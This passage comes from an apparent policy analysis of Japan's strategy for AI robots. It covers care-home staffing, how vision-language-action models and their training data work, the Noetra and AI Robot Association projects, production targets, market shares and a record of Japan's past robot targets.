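The case against letting homes cut a tenth of their staff is that sensors can report a fall but cannot pick anyone up. If two residents fall at the same time, a home needs two people, however good its software is. The technology also saved less time in the ministry's trials than this cut would remove. Monitoring sensors saved 17 minutes and record software saved six, while a tenth of an eight-hour shift is 48 minutes. A home would need to save much more than the average to make the cut without giving the remaining staff more work. The three-month test is meant to identify such homes,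 but a committee may find it hard to object to a plan that management favours.

The exception may matter less than either side expects, because most homes employ more people than the law requires. The ministry puts the average at one worker for every 2.6 residents in specified facilities and one for every two in the main type of nursing home. The government aims to change staffing levels by 33.2% by 2040. If this means a third more residents per worker, the average nursing home would go from two residents per worker to about 2.7, still within the normal legal limit. Homes could then make large staff cuts without using the exception, and protecting the quality of care would depend more on inspections and the data that homes report than on the legal minimum.

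### Hospitals

The plans for hospitals are much less developed than those for care homes, since the May roadmap left medicine for later.

A 2026 trial in Nagoya put a wheeled humanoid in a hospital. Wheels suit a hospital's smooth floors and lifts, and a robot with arms could in principle also handle the things it carries. Moving linen, meals and supplies between departments would be the work closest to the roadmap's early tasks. A hospital has more of this work than a small care home, and it continues all night, so a robot could run for more hours.

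In a hospital, a robot that moves between wards could spread infection unless staff clean it, and it must not block a corridor when a team is rushing to an emergency. A late blood sample can delay treatment, whereas a late meal is only an inconvenience. Like care homes, hospitals get most of their income from fees set by the state. A hospital trial would have to measure how many hours the robot worked, how much help it needed, and whether nurses spent more time with patients as a result.

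## The AI that is meant to run the robots

The amount of work a robot saves in a warehouse or a care home depends largely on the AI that controls it. The strategy relies on robot foundation models, which developers train on recordings of many robots and tasks. Japan is funding two domestic efforts. The company Noetra is building a general model that handles text, images, video and sound, and the AI Robot Association is building a model specifically for robots.

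### From a command to a movement

A taught factory arm follows stored positions, so if a part lies two centimetres to the left of where the engineer placed it, the arm welds the wrong spot. A robot run by a vision-language-action model (VLA) instead works out each movement from what its cameras show and what someone has told it to do.

For example, a shop assistant might tell a robot to put the green tea in the gap on the second shelf. A typical VLA robot would then go through five steps:

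1. Cameras on its head and wrist take pictures. Software cuts each picture into small squares and converts every square into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the command and the angles of the robot's joints.
2. A large neural network relates all these lists to one another. Its developers first trained it on pictures and text from the web, so it can link the words "green tea" to the squares that show a green label.
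3. The network produces a short series of movements, perhaps one second's worth, with a position for the hand and fingers at each moment.
4. A conventional controller turns the positions into motor currents, hundreds of times a second. A separate safety system can stop the motors if somebody comes too close.
5. The cameras take new pictures and the cycle starts again. If a customer has pushed the bottle aside, the next series of movements allows for it.

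A longer job, such as restocking a whole shelf, also needs a plan. A second model that handles images and text can split the job into short commands. Officials consider this family of models the leading approach for now, but the strategy allows for others. One is the world model, which predicts how a scene will change, such as whether a bottle will tip over if the robot pushes it.

The network also has to be quick. If it took a second to react, a hand moving at 50 centimetres a second would travel half a metre before responding. The largest models are too slow and use too much power to run on a battery-powered machine, so developers often train a small model to reproduce the answers of a large one. This is called distillation, and officials see it as one of the main uses for Noetra's model.

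VLA robots are harder to predict than taught arms. An engineer who has watched a taught arm weld one bracket knows how it will weld the next. Nobody can test a VLA robot on every shelf it will encounter, and a reflection on a bottle might change its movement. Officials list reliability, safety, long tasks and testing methods among the problems developers still have to solve.

### Demonstration, trial and error, and simulation

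Most VLA robots learn first by imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network to make this error as small as possible across all the recordings:

Error = average of (movement the model predicts − movement the person made)²

People are slower and clumsier working by remote control than with their own hands, and a robot that learns by imitating them copies this. It also learns little about recovering from mistakes. If its hand drifts a centimetre to the left, it faces a situation that a skilled operator never got into, so its next movement may be even worse. Developers therefore also record people stepping in to correct the robot.

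In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different movements and receives a score, such as one point for each bottle that ends up standing on the shelf. Training makes the movements that scored well more likely. The robot can become faster than its human teacher, but it may need thousands of attempts and will break some bottles. The score also has to cover everything that matters, because a robot that earns points only for speed may learn to shove bottles into place.

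Developers can avoid the broken bottles by training robots in simulation first. A thousand simulated robots running at ten times normal speed get 10,000 hours of practice in an hour. But a simulator only approximates friction, soft packaging and worn gears, so a grip that always works on a simulated bottle may fail on a wet one. Developers call this the gap between simulation and reality, and they reduce it by randomly varying the simulated friction, weight and lighting so that the robot learns movements that work under many conditions. This has worked better for walking than for handling objects, because a foot on a hard floor is easier to simulate than fingers on a bag of crisps.

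Officials say the gap could hinder the wide use of robots. They plan more realistic simulators and full-size copies of workplaces, where developers can adjust a model on a real machine before it reaches a customer.

### The data loop

Language models learned from text already on the web. There is no comparable store of recordings of robots handling objects, so robot developers have to make their own. The strategy therefore relies on its data loop, in which robots at work supply the recordings that improve later robots.

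The loop would supply data quickly once many robots were at work. The AI Robot Association plans to collect one million hours of recordings. If the 350,000 robots planned for 2030 all ran at once, they would produce that many in less than three hours. But 1,000 robots that each ran for 1,000 hours a year would take a year. The loop supplies the least data at the start, when the models are poor and developers need data most.

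The recordings also have to be varied. A robot that fills the same shelf every night produces thousands of nearly identical recordings, so a model would probably learn more from a hundred shops with one robot each than from one warehouse with a hundred robots. The need for variety conflicts with Jin Tomioka's advice to begin with one or two committed companies. That approach might put robots to work sooner, but it would produce recordings from fewer kinds of workplace.

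Incompatible data are another weak point. According to the strategy, recordings differ in format, detail and quality between companies, machines and processes. Even a small timing mismatch can ruin a recording. If a robot's camera clock runs 0.2 seconds behind its joint clock and its hand moves at 50 centimetres a second, the recording puts the hand ten centimetres from where it was. A model trained on it would learn to close the fingers in the wrong place. Officials want companies to synchronise clocks, label what happens in each recording, remove noise, settle who holds the rights and make people unrecognisable, all of which costs money before anyone benefits.

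Common data formats already exist. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot is releasing an open dataset, AgiBot World 2026, whose first part contains hundreds of hours of real-world recordings for imitation learning, according to The Robot Report. Humanoid.guide's *AgiBot World 2026 Dataset Targets Real-World Humanoid Training* explains that the files are in the widely used LeRobot format, so other developers can use them with existing tools. Japanese companies could adopt the same format, but that would not make all data interchangeable, because a robot with a two-pronged gripper can make little use of data on the finger movements of a five-fingered hand.

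Companies may also refuse to share their recordings. A film of a workshop's welding shows its customers' parts and the techniques that make its welds good, and a film from a care home shows residents in bed. Because sharing is risky and each company gains from the others' recordings, many will wait for others to go first. Officials propose "data spaces", in which each company keeps its own data, decides who may use them and can trace what happens to them. This might satisfy a company that worries about leaks, but it gives a company that doesn't want to help its competitors less reason to share, unless it gets a better model or a subsidy in return.

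Foreign makers could also benefit from the loop. An imported robot in a Japanese warehouse could send its recordings to its maker abroad. Japan might then have plenty of robots while their data improved foreign companies' models. To prevent this, the strategy calls for closed networks, access controls and rules on storing and transferring data.

Officials admit that Japan has fallen behind in language models, where success has depended on huge amounts of web text and computing power. They are betting on the loop because they expect success in robotics to depend more on combining AI with good hardware, running it safely in real workplaces and improving it there. Japanese manufacturers have long experience of all three, and nobody can download their factory data from the web.

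The weak point in this argument is the kind of data factories have. A robot arm that has repeated one taught weld a million times has recorded almost nothing about what to do when a part is out of place. Maintenance records and force measurements may be more useful, but Japan, like its competitors, still has to collect new recordings to train a general-purpose robot. The government is also hedging, since its most expensive AI project is an attempt to catch up in computing power.

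### Noetra's general model

SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda founded the company now called Noetra, each with a stake of more than 10%, according to The Nation's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* (April 2026). SoftBank and NEC were to develop the AI, and Honda was to use it first, in self-driving vehicles, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). Noetra announced that 44 companies and organisations had invested by July, including three of Japan's best-known makers of factory robots, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, used to build language models at SoftBank and calls the venture a last chance for Japan, according to The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*.

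METI is providing 387.3 billion yen for a project called FRONTia, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. This is the first year's share of a planned 1 trillion yen, the consultancy IDC (2026) says. The project runs for five years, from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2030. The public research funding agency NEDO manages it and pays for the work as a commission, because the agency doubts that any private company in Japan could afford the computing equipment alone.

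The later payments are not certain. Under NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the project's basic plan, outside experts will test the model every year and compare it with progress elsewhere. They will also judge whether to revise the goals and whether to continue the project.

Their tests will probably rely on existing benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, since NEDO sees no established measure for models that combine images, sound and text. A model could do well on these without making any robot better at stacking boxes, so a more useful review would also run the model in a robot and measure how many boxes it stacks.

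The table sets Noetra's schedule beside those of the AI Robot Association and the robot target.

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| By March 2027 | Noetra starts releasing models for language and reasoning |
| April 2027 | Construction of Noetra's computing site begins |
| About June 2027 | The AI Robot Association releases a test version of its robot model |
| June 2028 | Noetra's computing site opens |
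| By March 2029 | Noetra's model handles text, images, video and sound |
| 2030 | 350,000 AI robots in Japan |
| By March 2031 | Noetra's model also handles space and physical properties |

Noetra's finished model will therefore arrive too late for the robots of 2030, which will have to run on the AI Robot Association's model, companies' own software or foreign models. Noetra matters more for the 2030s, when officials want most of the 10 million robots to start work.

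Its first goal is also modest. METI's slides from February 2026 describe a model with about the same basic abilities as the open models that Japanese companies already commonly use. Open models keep improving, so even this standard keeps rising.

Progress up to August was mainly organisational. Noetra started full-scale research in July and planned a team of about 100 engineers and researchers for its first year, according to GENIAC (2026), METI's support programme for AI developers. Noetra is starting on computers run by Japanese providers. The new site will have about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips.

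The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) leads a separate research track meant to supply new methods for Noetra's model. One of its five areas covers robots. In that area, Yukiyasu Domae's group is working on a VLA model for robots that cooperate with people, on transferring skills between robots with different bodies, and on adapting to changing workplaces. Transferring skills matters most for the data loop, because it would let a robot with a two-pronged gripper use some of what a robot with a five-fingered hand has learned.

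Officials give two main reasons for wanting a domestic model. Companies should be able to use it without exposing their factory data, and a foreign government could restrict access to foreign models. The second reason is weaker because Noetra will depend on American chips, which Washington could also restrict. IDC describes the arrangement as sovereignty built on dependence. Still, a domestic model offers some protection, because a country that already has the model and the chips can keep using them after a ban, while a company that rents a model over the internet can lose access immediately.

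### The AI Robot Association's open model

The AI Robot Association (AIRoA) works much more directly with robots. It plans to use hundreds of humanoid robots to record one million hours of work, and to train VLA models on the recordings, according to AIRoA's *AI Robot Association Careers*. NEDO is giving it 20.5 billion yen, according to an AIRoA job advertisement. That is about a fiftieth of the sum planned for FRONTia. AIRoA's contract runs from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2029.

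If one person steers each robot, a million hours would take 500 people a year, at 2,000 hours each. At 1,200 yen an hour, their wages would come to 1.2 billion yen, which the budget can easily cover. Robots, repairs, workplaces and labelling will probably cost much more than the wages.

AIRoA intends to let anyone use its data, models and tests. That should attract researchers and spare small companies the cost of starting from nothing. But Chinese and American competitors can also download the results, which fits badly with the government's wish to keep valuable workplace data in Japan. Noetra's approach is more restrictive, since NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* describes a release of its trained model within Japan. One compromise would be to publish recordings of common tasks, such as picking up boxes, and keep manufacturers' special processes private.

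The two models are supposed to be combined later. AIRoA will publish its test version around June 2027 and keep updating it. Officials want a further robot model, built on Noetra's, as soon as possible after that. Noetra's model would supply general knowledge, such as what a care home looks like and that soup spills, and robot recordings would supply the movements. METI also plans to collect data on friction and touch through GENIAC, which already helps developers pay for computing and for robots that gather data.

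This division of labour makes sense, but AIRoA's model is needed sooner. If the test version works well in 2027, small robot makers could adapt it in time for the first large wave of robots. If it is much worse than foreign models, they will have good reason to use those instead. Using foreign models could still help Japan reach 10 million robots, but it would not bring the independence that officials want.

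### What AI robots can do so far

Officials are cautious about today's AI robots. According to the roadmap, these robots mostly grip and release things, slowly and imprecisely, and cannot yet walk reliably. The pictures illustrating what AI robots are beginning to do come from the American company Figure and the Chinese company Galbot.

Companies report more encouraging results, although they choose which tasks to show. In November 2025 the American start-up Physical Intelligence reported that a robot had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and another had folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. The company said reinforcement learning had more than doubled the robots' output on some of the hardest tasks. In the same month Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory. That is about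 72 parts an hour, though the pace of the production line may have limited that rate.

These results are a year old, so the best robots can now do at least this much. They also partly support the roadmap. Folding laundry takes more skill than gripping and releasing, but a robot can try again if a shirt comes out crooked. Each robot also did only one job, which its developers had prepared it for, while a small shop would want the same machine to do several.

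A short demonstration also gives little evidence of the reliability that employers need. The supermarket robot in the earlier example works three hours a night at half a person's speed. If it places a bottle every 20 seconds, it handles 540 bottles a night, which would take a person 90 minutes. The next table assumes that an employee spends two minutes on each bottle the robot mishandles.

| Bottles placed correctly | Failures per night | Employee's time | Work saved per night |
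|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 1 minute | 89 minutes |
| 99% | 5 | 11 minutes | 79 minutes |
| 95% | 27 | 54 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 54 | 108 minutes | −18 minutes |

A robot that succeeds nine times out of ten makes more work for the shop than it saves, even if it looks impressive in a video. At 99%, it saves most of the employee's time but still interrupts them about every half hour. The success rate would have to reach around 99.9% before someone working alone could largely forget about the robot. A robot that detected its own mistakes and tried again could reach that rate sooner, which is why officials prefer tasks that allow a second attempt.

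### Which tasks are within reach

The roadmap lists about a dozen tasks that officials think companies could start automating within a year or two, including indoor carrying, cleaning shop floors, patrolling, restocking drinks and welding. For each, officials note which of nine technical areas need more work. Welding needs progress in only one area, producing movements the robot hasn't been taught. Patrolling needs it in six, including recognising surroundings, planning routes and coping with weather and dirt.

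Every task on this short list needs robots that produce movements without teaching, the problem that VLA models are meant to solve. Restocking drinks and loading mixed boxes depend on these models much more than carrying parts or patrolling a corridor, which a wheeled robot can do mostly with maps, distance sensors and route planning. Developers understand those technologies fairly well, so if progress with VLA models is slow, carrying, cleaning and patrolling are the most likely to go ahead anyway.

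Work done with the fingers is further off, because assembling parts, refitting machines for a new product, packing varied goods and dressing a care-home resident all need touch as well as sight. When a robot's hand closes around a small screw, the fingers hide it from the camera just when its exact position matters most. The robot has to feel whether the screw is straight and how hard its hand is pressing. It cannot learn this from recordings that contain only pictures and joint angles.

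NEDO has therefore invited proposals for a project on touch, worth up to 10 billion yen and lasting up to five years. The winners are to build sensitive sensors, and AI that corrects a movement when an object is softer than expected or slightly out of place. The roadmap also calls for special datasets and models for precise work, which suggests that officials do not expect one general model to be enough. A five-year project would end in the early 2030s, about when finger work is due to begin, so a delay in the research would leave little time to turn the results into products.

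## Whether enough robots can be built

Imported robots count towards the target of 10 million, but not towards the goal of winning more than 30% of the world market. The strategy sets no minimum share for domestic makers.

### From 350,000 robots to 10 million

If Japan has 350,000 AI robots in 2030, it needs 29 times as many ten years later. The steady yearly growth rate g follows from the two totals:

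(1 + g)¹⁰ = 10,000,000 ÷ 350,000 ≈ 28.6, so g ≈ 40%

| Year | Total at steady growth | Added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 490,000 | 140,000 |
| 2033 | 960,000 | 270,000 |
| 2035 | 1.87 million | 530,000 |
| 2037 | 3.66 million | 1.04 million |
| 2039 | 7.15 million | 2.04 million |
| 2040 | 10 million | 2.85 million |

On this path, almost half the robots would arrive in the last two years. Japan could have fewer than 2 million robots in 2035 and still be on schedule, so the growth rate would be a better early sign of failure than the total. If the number of robots grew by 30% a year instead of 40%, Japan would have only 4.8 million in 2040.

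If the growth were spread evenly, Japan would need to add 965,000 robots a year from 2031 to reach 10 million by 2040. But reaching 350,000 by 2030 takes only about 87,500 a year from 2027, so sales would have to jump 11-fold in a single year. The path would probably lie between the two.

These figures leave out replacements for worn-out robots. If the target means 10 million robots in use and each lasts eight years, the earliest ones would have to be replaced by 2040. At steady growth, this would raise installations in 2040 only slightly, from 2.85 million to about 3.04 million. At the even pace, robots installed in 2031 would wear out in 2039 and those installed in 2032 would wear out in 2040, so Japan would need 1.93 million new robots in each of those two years, twice as many as without replacements.

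Steady growth causes a bigger problem after 2040. If Japan wanted no more than 10 million robots, in 2041 it would replace only those bought in 2033, about 270,000, and sales would fall by 91% in one year. A company would be unwise to build a factory for the last surge in sales unless it expected demand to keep growing or planned to export. The export goal therefore also makes the domestic target more credible to manufacturers.

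### Output today

The latest figures for industrial robots come from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. The figure for service robots sold for professional use comes from an IFR press release, copied on LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Japanese output comes from the Japan Robot Association (JARA)'s *Orders, Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Applications*. The last column compares each figure with the even pace of 965,000 robots a year.

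| In 2025 | Robots | Japan's even pace would be |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in Japan | 36,219 | 27 times as many |
| Robots made in Japan | 207,004 | 4.7 times as many |
| Professional service robots sold worldwide | almost 250,000 | 3.9 times as many |
| Industrial robots installed in China | 354,000 | 2.7 times as many |
| Industrial robots installed worldwide | over 600,000 | 1.6 times as many |

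Factories worldwide use about 5 million industrial robots, half of Japan's target. Japan had 450,500 in 2024, according to a federation release on Presseportal.

Past growth has also been much slower than 40% a year. Worldwide installations of industrial robots tripled between 2013 and 2023, growing about 12% a year. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year. Sales of professional service robots grew by 24% in 2025. If they kept growing that fast, the world would buy about 6.3 million in 2040, and Japan would need 45% of them to stay on the steady path. This estimate is rough because the federation's figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year.

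Building 10 million robots by 2040 is not impossible for manufacturers, though. Companies sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mostly simple household machines, and Japan's car industry builds around 8 million vehicles a year, each far heavier and more complicated than a robot that carries boxes. Factories can produce millions of machines once the design is settled and orders are reliable, but AI robots do not yet have settled designs or reliable orders.

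Production of parts would have to grow faster than production of robots. A wheeled robot with two seven-jointed arms needs at least 16 motors, so 2.85 million of these robots would need about 46 million motors. If each of the 207,004 robots Japan made in 2025 had six joints, they needed about 1.2 million motors in total. Robots that only carry or patrol need far fewer motors, so the increase would depend on how many robots have arms.

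### A strong export industry with a weak home market

Japanese robot makers received orders worth 1.05 trillion yen in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and JARA expects a record 1.22 trillion yen in 2026, according to M Report's *JARA Forecasts Industrial Robot Orders to Reach Record ¥1.22 Trillion in 2026*. In the third quarter of 2026, JARA's members produced 51,414 robots and took orders for 67,003, according to its *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026). Since orders exceeded production, this suggests that the factories already have little spare capacity for a new product.

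Exports made up 82% of shipments in that quarter, by both number and value. Makers shipped only 9,177 robots within Japan, almost two-thirds of them to the electrical and car industries. JARA's detailed table lists just 367 for loading and unloading goods in Japan, although the government wants 1.6 million robots in logistics by 2040. The real number is higher because some warehouse robots come from companies outside the association, but Japan's established robot makers clearly sell little to this field.

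Installations of industrial robots in Japan also fell by 19% in 2025, and the United States overtook Japan as the second-largest market. The federation expects slight growth in Japan but no major recovery soon. Shipments within Japan rose by 20% in the third quarter of 2026, but partly because sales to car makers had been weak a year earlier.

JARA's total also covers machines that few people would call robots. Electronic component mounters, which place chips and other parts on circuit boards, made up 12% of the units exported in the quarter but almost half the export value. They cost about 20 million yen each, against an average of about 3.1 million for the other exports. Demand linked to AI investment is helping mounter sales, so the record orders are weaker evidence than they appear that Japan can mass-produce mobile robots.

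### What Japan's 70% share measures

Officials often mention that Japan has about 70% of the industrial robot market. The strategy's figure is for 2024 and comes from a survey by the funding agency NEDO. METI's slides from January 2026 give a breakdown by value for 2022, also from NEDO. The last column below combines the two markets, weighted by size.

| Companies from | Industrial robots (0.8 trillion yen) | Service robots (2.8 trillion yen) | Both |
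|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 65.9% | 11.7% | 24% |
| United States | 0.5% | 35.5% | 28% |
| China | 15.1% | 33.3% | 29% |
| Europe | 16.1% | 15.2% | 15% |
| Others | 2.4% | 4.3% | 4% |

Japan was strongest in the smaller market. Across both markets it had about a quarter of sales, not far behind China and the United States, so the goal of 30% is less extreme than it looks next to the 11.7% share alone. But METI counts drones as service robots, while the strategy mostly leaves them out, and the goal is for multi-purpose robots, which hardly anyone sold in 2022.

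The table sorts sales by the company's nationality, so a robot that a Japanese company builds in China counts as Japanese. The shares are based on value, so one expensive robot can count for more than several cheap ones.

METI's 70% share for Japanese companies does not match other counts. Chinese makers sold 195,000 industrial robots in China alone in 2025, almost a third of the world total, so Japanese companies cannot have had 70% of all units that year. METI also seems to count a narrow market. It puts the whole world market in 2022 at 0.8 trillion yen, but JARA's *ロボット産業ビジョン 2050* (2025) reports that factories in Japan alone produced robots worth 1.02 trillion yen that year. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts yearly installations at a record $16.7 billion, or about 2.5 trillion yen. METI's 70% is therefore good evidence that Japanese companies lead in some valuable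 kinds of factory robot, but not that they make 70% of the world's robots.

### Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki and SoftBank

Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki have focused more on putting AI into factory robots than on developing humanoids, according to the municipal robot centre in Kitakyushu, where Yaskawa is based. The centre thinks this AI is most likely to be used in collaborative robots, which are arms that can work beside people without a fence. Such an arm on a moving base would fit the strategy's definition of a multi-purpose robot, so the companies could build on their existing work.

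Just before Tokyo's International Robot Exhibition in December 2025, Fanuc announced an AI partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yaskawa announced one with SoftBank. Fanuc, which had previously kept its controls closed, also published software that lets outside developers control its robots through ROS 2, a widely used open-source system. A start-up with a good AI model can now try it on a Fanuc arm instead of designing an arm itself. But few of the Japanese firms that install robots have experience with ROS, according to the Kitakyushu centre, so open controls will not immediately lead to more working robots.

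Kawasaki has been developing a humanoid called Kaleido for about a decade but has not yet sold it in large numbers. The company also has influence on policy through its president, Yasuhiko Hashimoto, who chairs JARA and was one of the ten experts who prepared the outline of the strategy in 2025.

In October 2025 SoftBank agreed to buy the robot business of the Swiss-based company ABB, one of the world's largest makers of factory robots, for about $5.4 billion. SoftBank also helped found Noetra, and could therefore combine a domestic AI model with ABB's established range of robots. But ABB builds its robots in Sweden, China and the United States. NEDO sorts sales by the nationality of the company, so Japan's share of the market could rise without Japan making any more robots.

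Japan's start-ups most focused on AI robots are much smaller than their American rivals. According to METI, Mujin, which makes warehouse robots, had raised 59.6 billion yen in total by December 2025, and Telexistence had raised over 27.5 billion. The American humanoid maker Figure raised more than 150 billion yen in September 2025 alone. Funding is not the only factor, however. China's Unitree already sells humanoids, although it raised only about 20 to 25 billion yen in its 2025 round, less than Mujin raised that December.

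### Motors, reducers and sensors

Officials hope that Japan's strength in parts will carry over to the new robots. The most important part is the actuator, which moves a joint. It usually combines a motor, a reducer, a sensor that measures the joint's position, bearings and electronics. In slides from October 2025, METI identified actuators and sensors as the humanoid parts that both account for a large share of the cost and do most to distinguish one product from another.

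A reducer is a gearbox that lowers a motor's speed and raises its turning force. An electric motor works best when it spins fast, but a robot's elbow has to turn slowly and lift a load. If a motor turns 3,000 times a minute, a 100-to-1 reducer makes the elbow turn 30 times a minute with almost 100 times the turning force. Welding robots need reducers with very little play, because a tiny error at the shoulder becomes a large one at the end of a long arm. Japanese companies such as Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco are known for these precise reducers.

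Many humanoids instead use a stronger motor with simpler gears, often at a ratio of around 10 to 1. The joint is less precise, but it gives way more easily when the robot bumps into something or puts its foot down hard, and cameras and AI can correct small errors as the robot moves. According to METI, the main suppliers of this type of actuator are Chinese.

Japan's advantage in parts therefore depends partly on what the robots do. A robot that carries trays does not need the precision of a welding arm, but one that assembles small parts might, so Japan's precise gears could matter more in the 2030s, when the roadmap moves on to finger work. Sensors may be a safer strength, since every design needs vision and touch.

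Electric cars have also made robot parts cheaper. METI cites a laser distance sensor whose price fell from $7,999 to $4,000 in four years because car makers needed such sensors in large numbers. Lower prices help robot makers everywhere, but most of all where companies already mass-produce electric cars, and China makes far more of them than Japan does.

The strategy supports designing and making motors, reducers and sensors in Japan, partly for economic security. Assembling robots in Japan from Chinese actuators would help exports, but a trade dispute could still stop production.

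### Humanoids, mobile robots and prices

Companies worldwide sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids for professional use in 2025, according to the federation, which counts only those taller than 140 centimetres. *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026) compares this with the roughly 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024. If humanoid sales doubled every year, they would reach about 900,000 in 2032, close to what Japan alone would need each year to meet its target at an even pace. The federation says most humanoids still do specialised jobs and often need a person to steer them remotely.

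Wheeled robots are much further ahead than humanoids. Companies sold 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics in 2025, 21% more than the year before and 47% of all professional service robots sold. The roadmap begins with carrying and patrolling, so wheeled robots are the better guide to the next few years.

The federation's release does not break down these sales by country, but METI's October slides give some idea of which countries lead. They list nine companies with early uses of multi-purpose robots. Five are American, three are Chinese, one is Canadian and none are Japanese.

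The next table gives some robot prices, at 150 yen to the dollar. The robots do very different jobs, so the table shows the range of prices rather than which robot is the best value.

| Robot | Country | Price or unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1, a humanoid | China | $5,900 |
| Pudu BellaBot, a serving robot | China | $15,900 |
| Average exported welding robot, third quarter of 2026 | Japan | about $17,000 |
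| Kassow KR1805, a seven-jointed arm | Denmark | $52,700 |
| Multi-purpose robot in McKinsey's forecast | China | $30,000 |
| Multi-purpose robot in McKinsey's forecast | Europe and America | $40,000 |

The R1 is cheap, but METI lists Unitree's humanoids as machines for entertainment, research and education, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of a robot that can work a shift. The two McKinsey figures are more useful. They are assumed unit costs after mass production has lowered them, and the figure for Chinese makers is a quarter lower than the one for Western makers. METI does not give a separate figure for Japan.

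Volume explains much of such gaps. Manufacturers often find that each doubling of total output cuts unit cost by a fairly constant percentage, because workers get faster, suppliers give discounts and engineers remove unnecessary parts. If each doubling saves 15%, a company that has built eight times as many robots as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.85³, or 61%, of its rival's. The rival can catch up only by selling many robots, which is hard to do at a higher price.

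### Serving robots in Japanese restaurants

Japanese restaurants quickly adopted one kind of service robot, and much of the benefit went to a Chinese manufacturer. The BellaBot, made by Pudu in Shenzhen, is a set of shelves on wheels with a cat's face on a screen. Skylark, which runs the Gusto chain of family restaurants, announced at the end of 2022 that it had put 3,000 of them into about 2,100 restaurants. The roll-out took about a year and a half.

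The task suited a simple machine, so Skylark didn't have to wait for a robot foundation model or a humanoid. An employee loads the dishes, the robot drives to the table, and the customer takes the dishes off the shelf, so the robot never has to grip anything. Restaurant floors are flat, and a chain can use the same machine in hundreds of similar buildings. The robot's price also fell from $20,000 to $15,900.

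Skylark's roll-out is encouraging for the 10 million target. Japanese customers accepted the robots, and a large chain could introduce thousands of them within two years once they were good and cheap enough. But Japan would need more than 3,000 roll-outs of that size to reach the target, and it is unclear whether a machine with such a narrow job would count as an AI robot.

Service robots show why the 30% goal could be hard to reach. JARA says foreign models are sweeping the Japanese market, even though Japanese engineers began research on such robots early and built many prototypes. It gives several reasons. Developers often started with a technology they had rather than a customer's problem. Each field looked too small or uncertain to justify mass production, so prices stayed high. Japan also has too few companies that run robots as a service for customers.

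A subsidy for buyers would not solve all of this. If the government had paid half the price of every serving robot in 2021, restaurants would probably have bought even more BellaBots. Support for buyers helps Japanese makers only if they have a competitive product ready or the rules favour Japanese products.

### Japanese experience or Chinese volume?

The case for Japanese makers rests mainly on reliability. Their factory robots run for long hours under heavy loads, and the companies know how to maintain them and keep them safe. By McKinsey's figures, a Western robot costs $10,000 (1.5 million yen) more than a Chinese one. If the gap is the same for a Japanese robot, the extra cost over eight years is 187,500 yen a year. At 1,200 yen an hour, the robot would have to save 156 more hours of work a year to make up for it. In the middle case used earlier, a robot works for 80% of 2,500 hours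 at half a person's speed. A Japanese robot would have to work for 92.5% of those hours. A well-made robot could plausibly manage that, but it would make up for its higher price only if Chinese robots did not become equally reliable.

Japanese companies also have established customers in manufacturing, and some buyers have reasons to avoid foreign robots. The armed forces and the police are unlikely to want a Chinese machine that films their buildings, and a factory may not want one to record its processes. Foreign companies can also compete in China itself, where local makers' share of the industrial robot market fell from 57% to 55% last year and foreign companies' sales grew by roughly a quarter.

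The case for Chinese makers rests on volume and price. China had about 2 million industrial robots in use in 2024, about 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). It installs almost ten times as many as Japan each year. Its output of industrial robots rose 29.1% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Xinhua's *前三季度我国工业机器人产量同比增长29.1%* (2026). A maker with such a large home market can lower its costs there before it sells any robots in Japan.

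The size of China's market also makes the 30% goal harder. METI expects China to account for more than half the world market for multi-purpose robots if present trends and policies continue. If Japanese companies sold almost nothing there, they would need over 60% of sales everywhere else to reach the goal. If each robot sold for $40,000, McKinsey's Western unit cost, sales of 20 trillion yen would mean about 3.3 million robots a year. Japan's own purchases in 2040 could account for most of those sales, but only if nearly all the robots it bought were Japanese-made.

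Chinese makers seem better placed to supply simple robots that carry, clean and patrol, because price matters a lot to shops and small warehouses and the jobs need less precision. Japanese makers have a better chance in factories, where they already have customers and a stopped robot can hold up a whole production line. But the plan calls for 2.21 million robots in factories, compared with 3.13 million in logistics and retail combined.

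If Japanese companies supplied 80% of the factory robots and 30% of all the others, they would build about 4.1 million of the 10 million, and Japan would import the rest. They would still have to make an average of about 410,000 AI robots a year for ten years. That is twice as many as all the robots Japan produced in 2025, most of which were exported.

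## Japan's earlier robot targets and their results

In 2015, Japan's government set a target of multiplying the market for robots outside factories by 20, to 1.2 trillion yen, by 2020. In 2022, Japanese companies' worldwide sales of such robots were still less than a third of that amount. Factory robots spread quickly from the 1980s, but factories are very unlike the workplaces in most of the 18 fields covered by the new strategy.

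The table sets the main targets and forecasts beside the closest results. Several results are only rough matches for what the target measured.

| Date | Target or forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Robot industry grows from 0.6 trillion yen to 2.8 trillion in 2020 and 9.7 trillion in 2035 | Japan made 0.77 trillion yen of industrial robots in 2020 |
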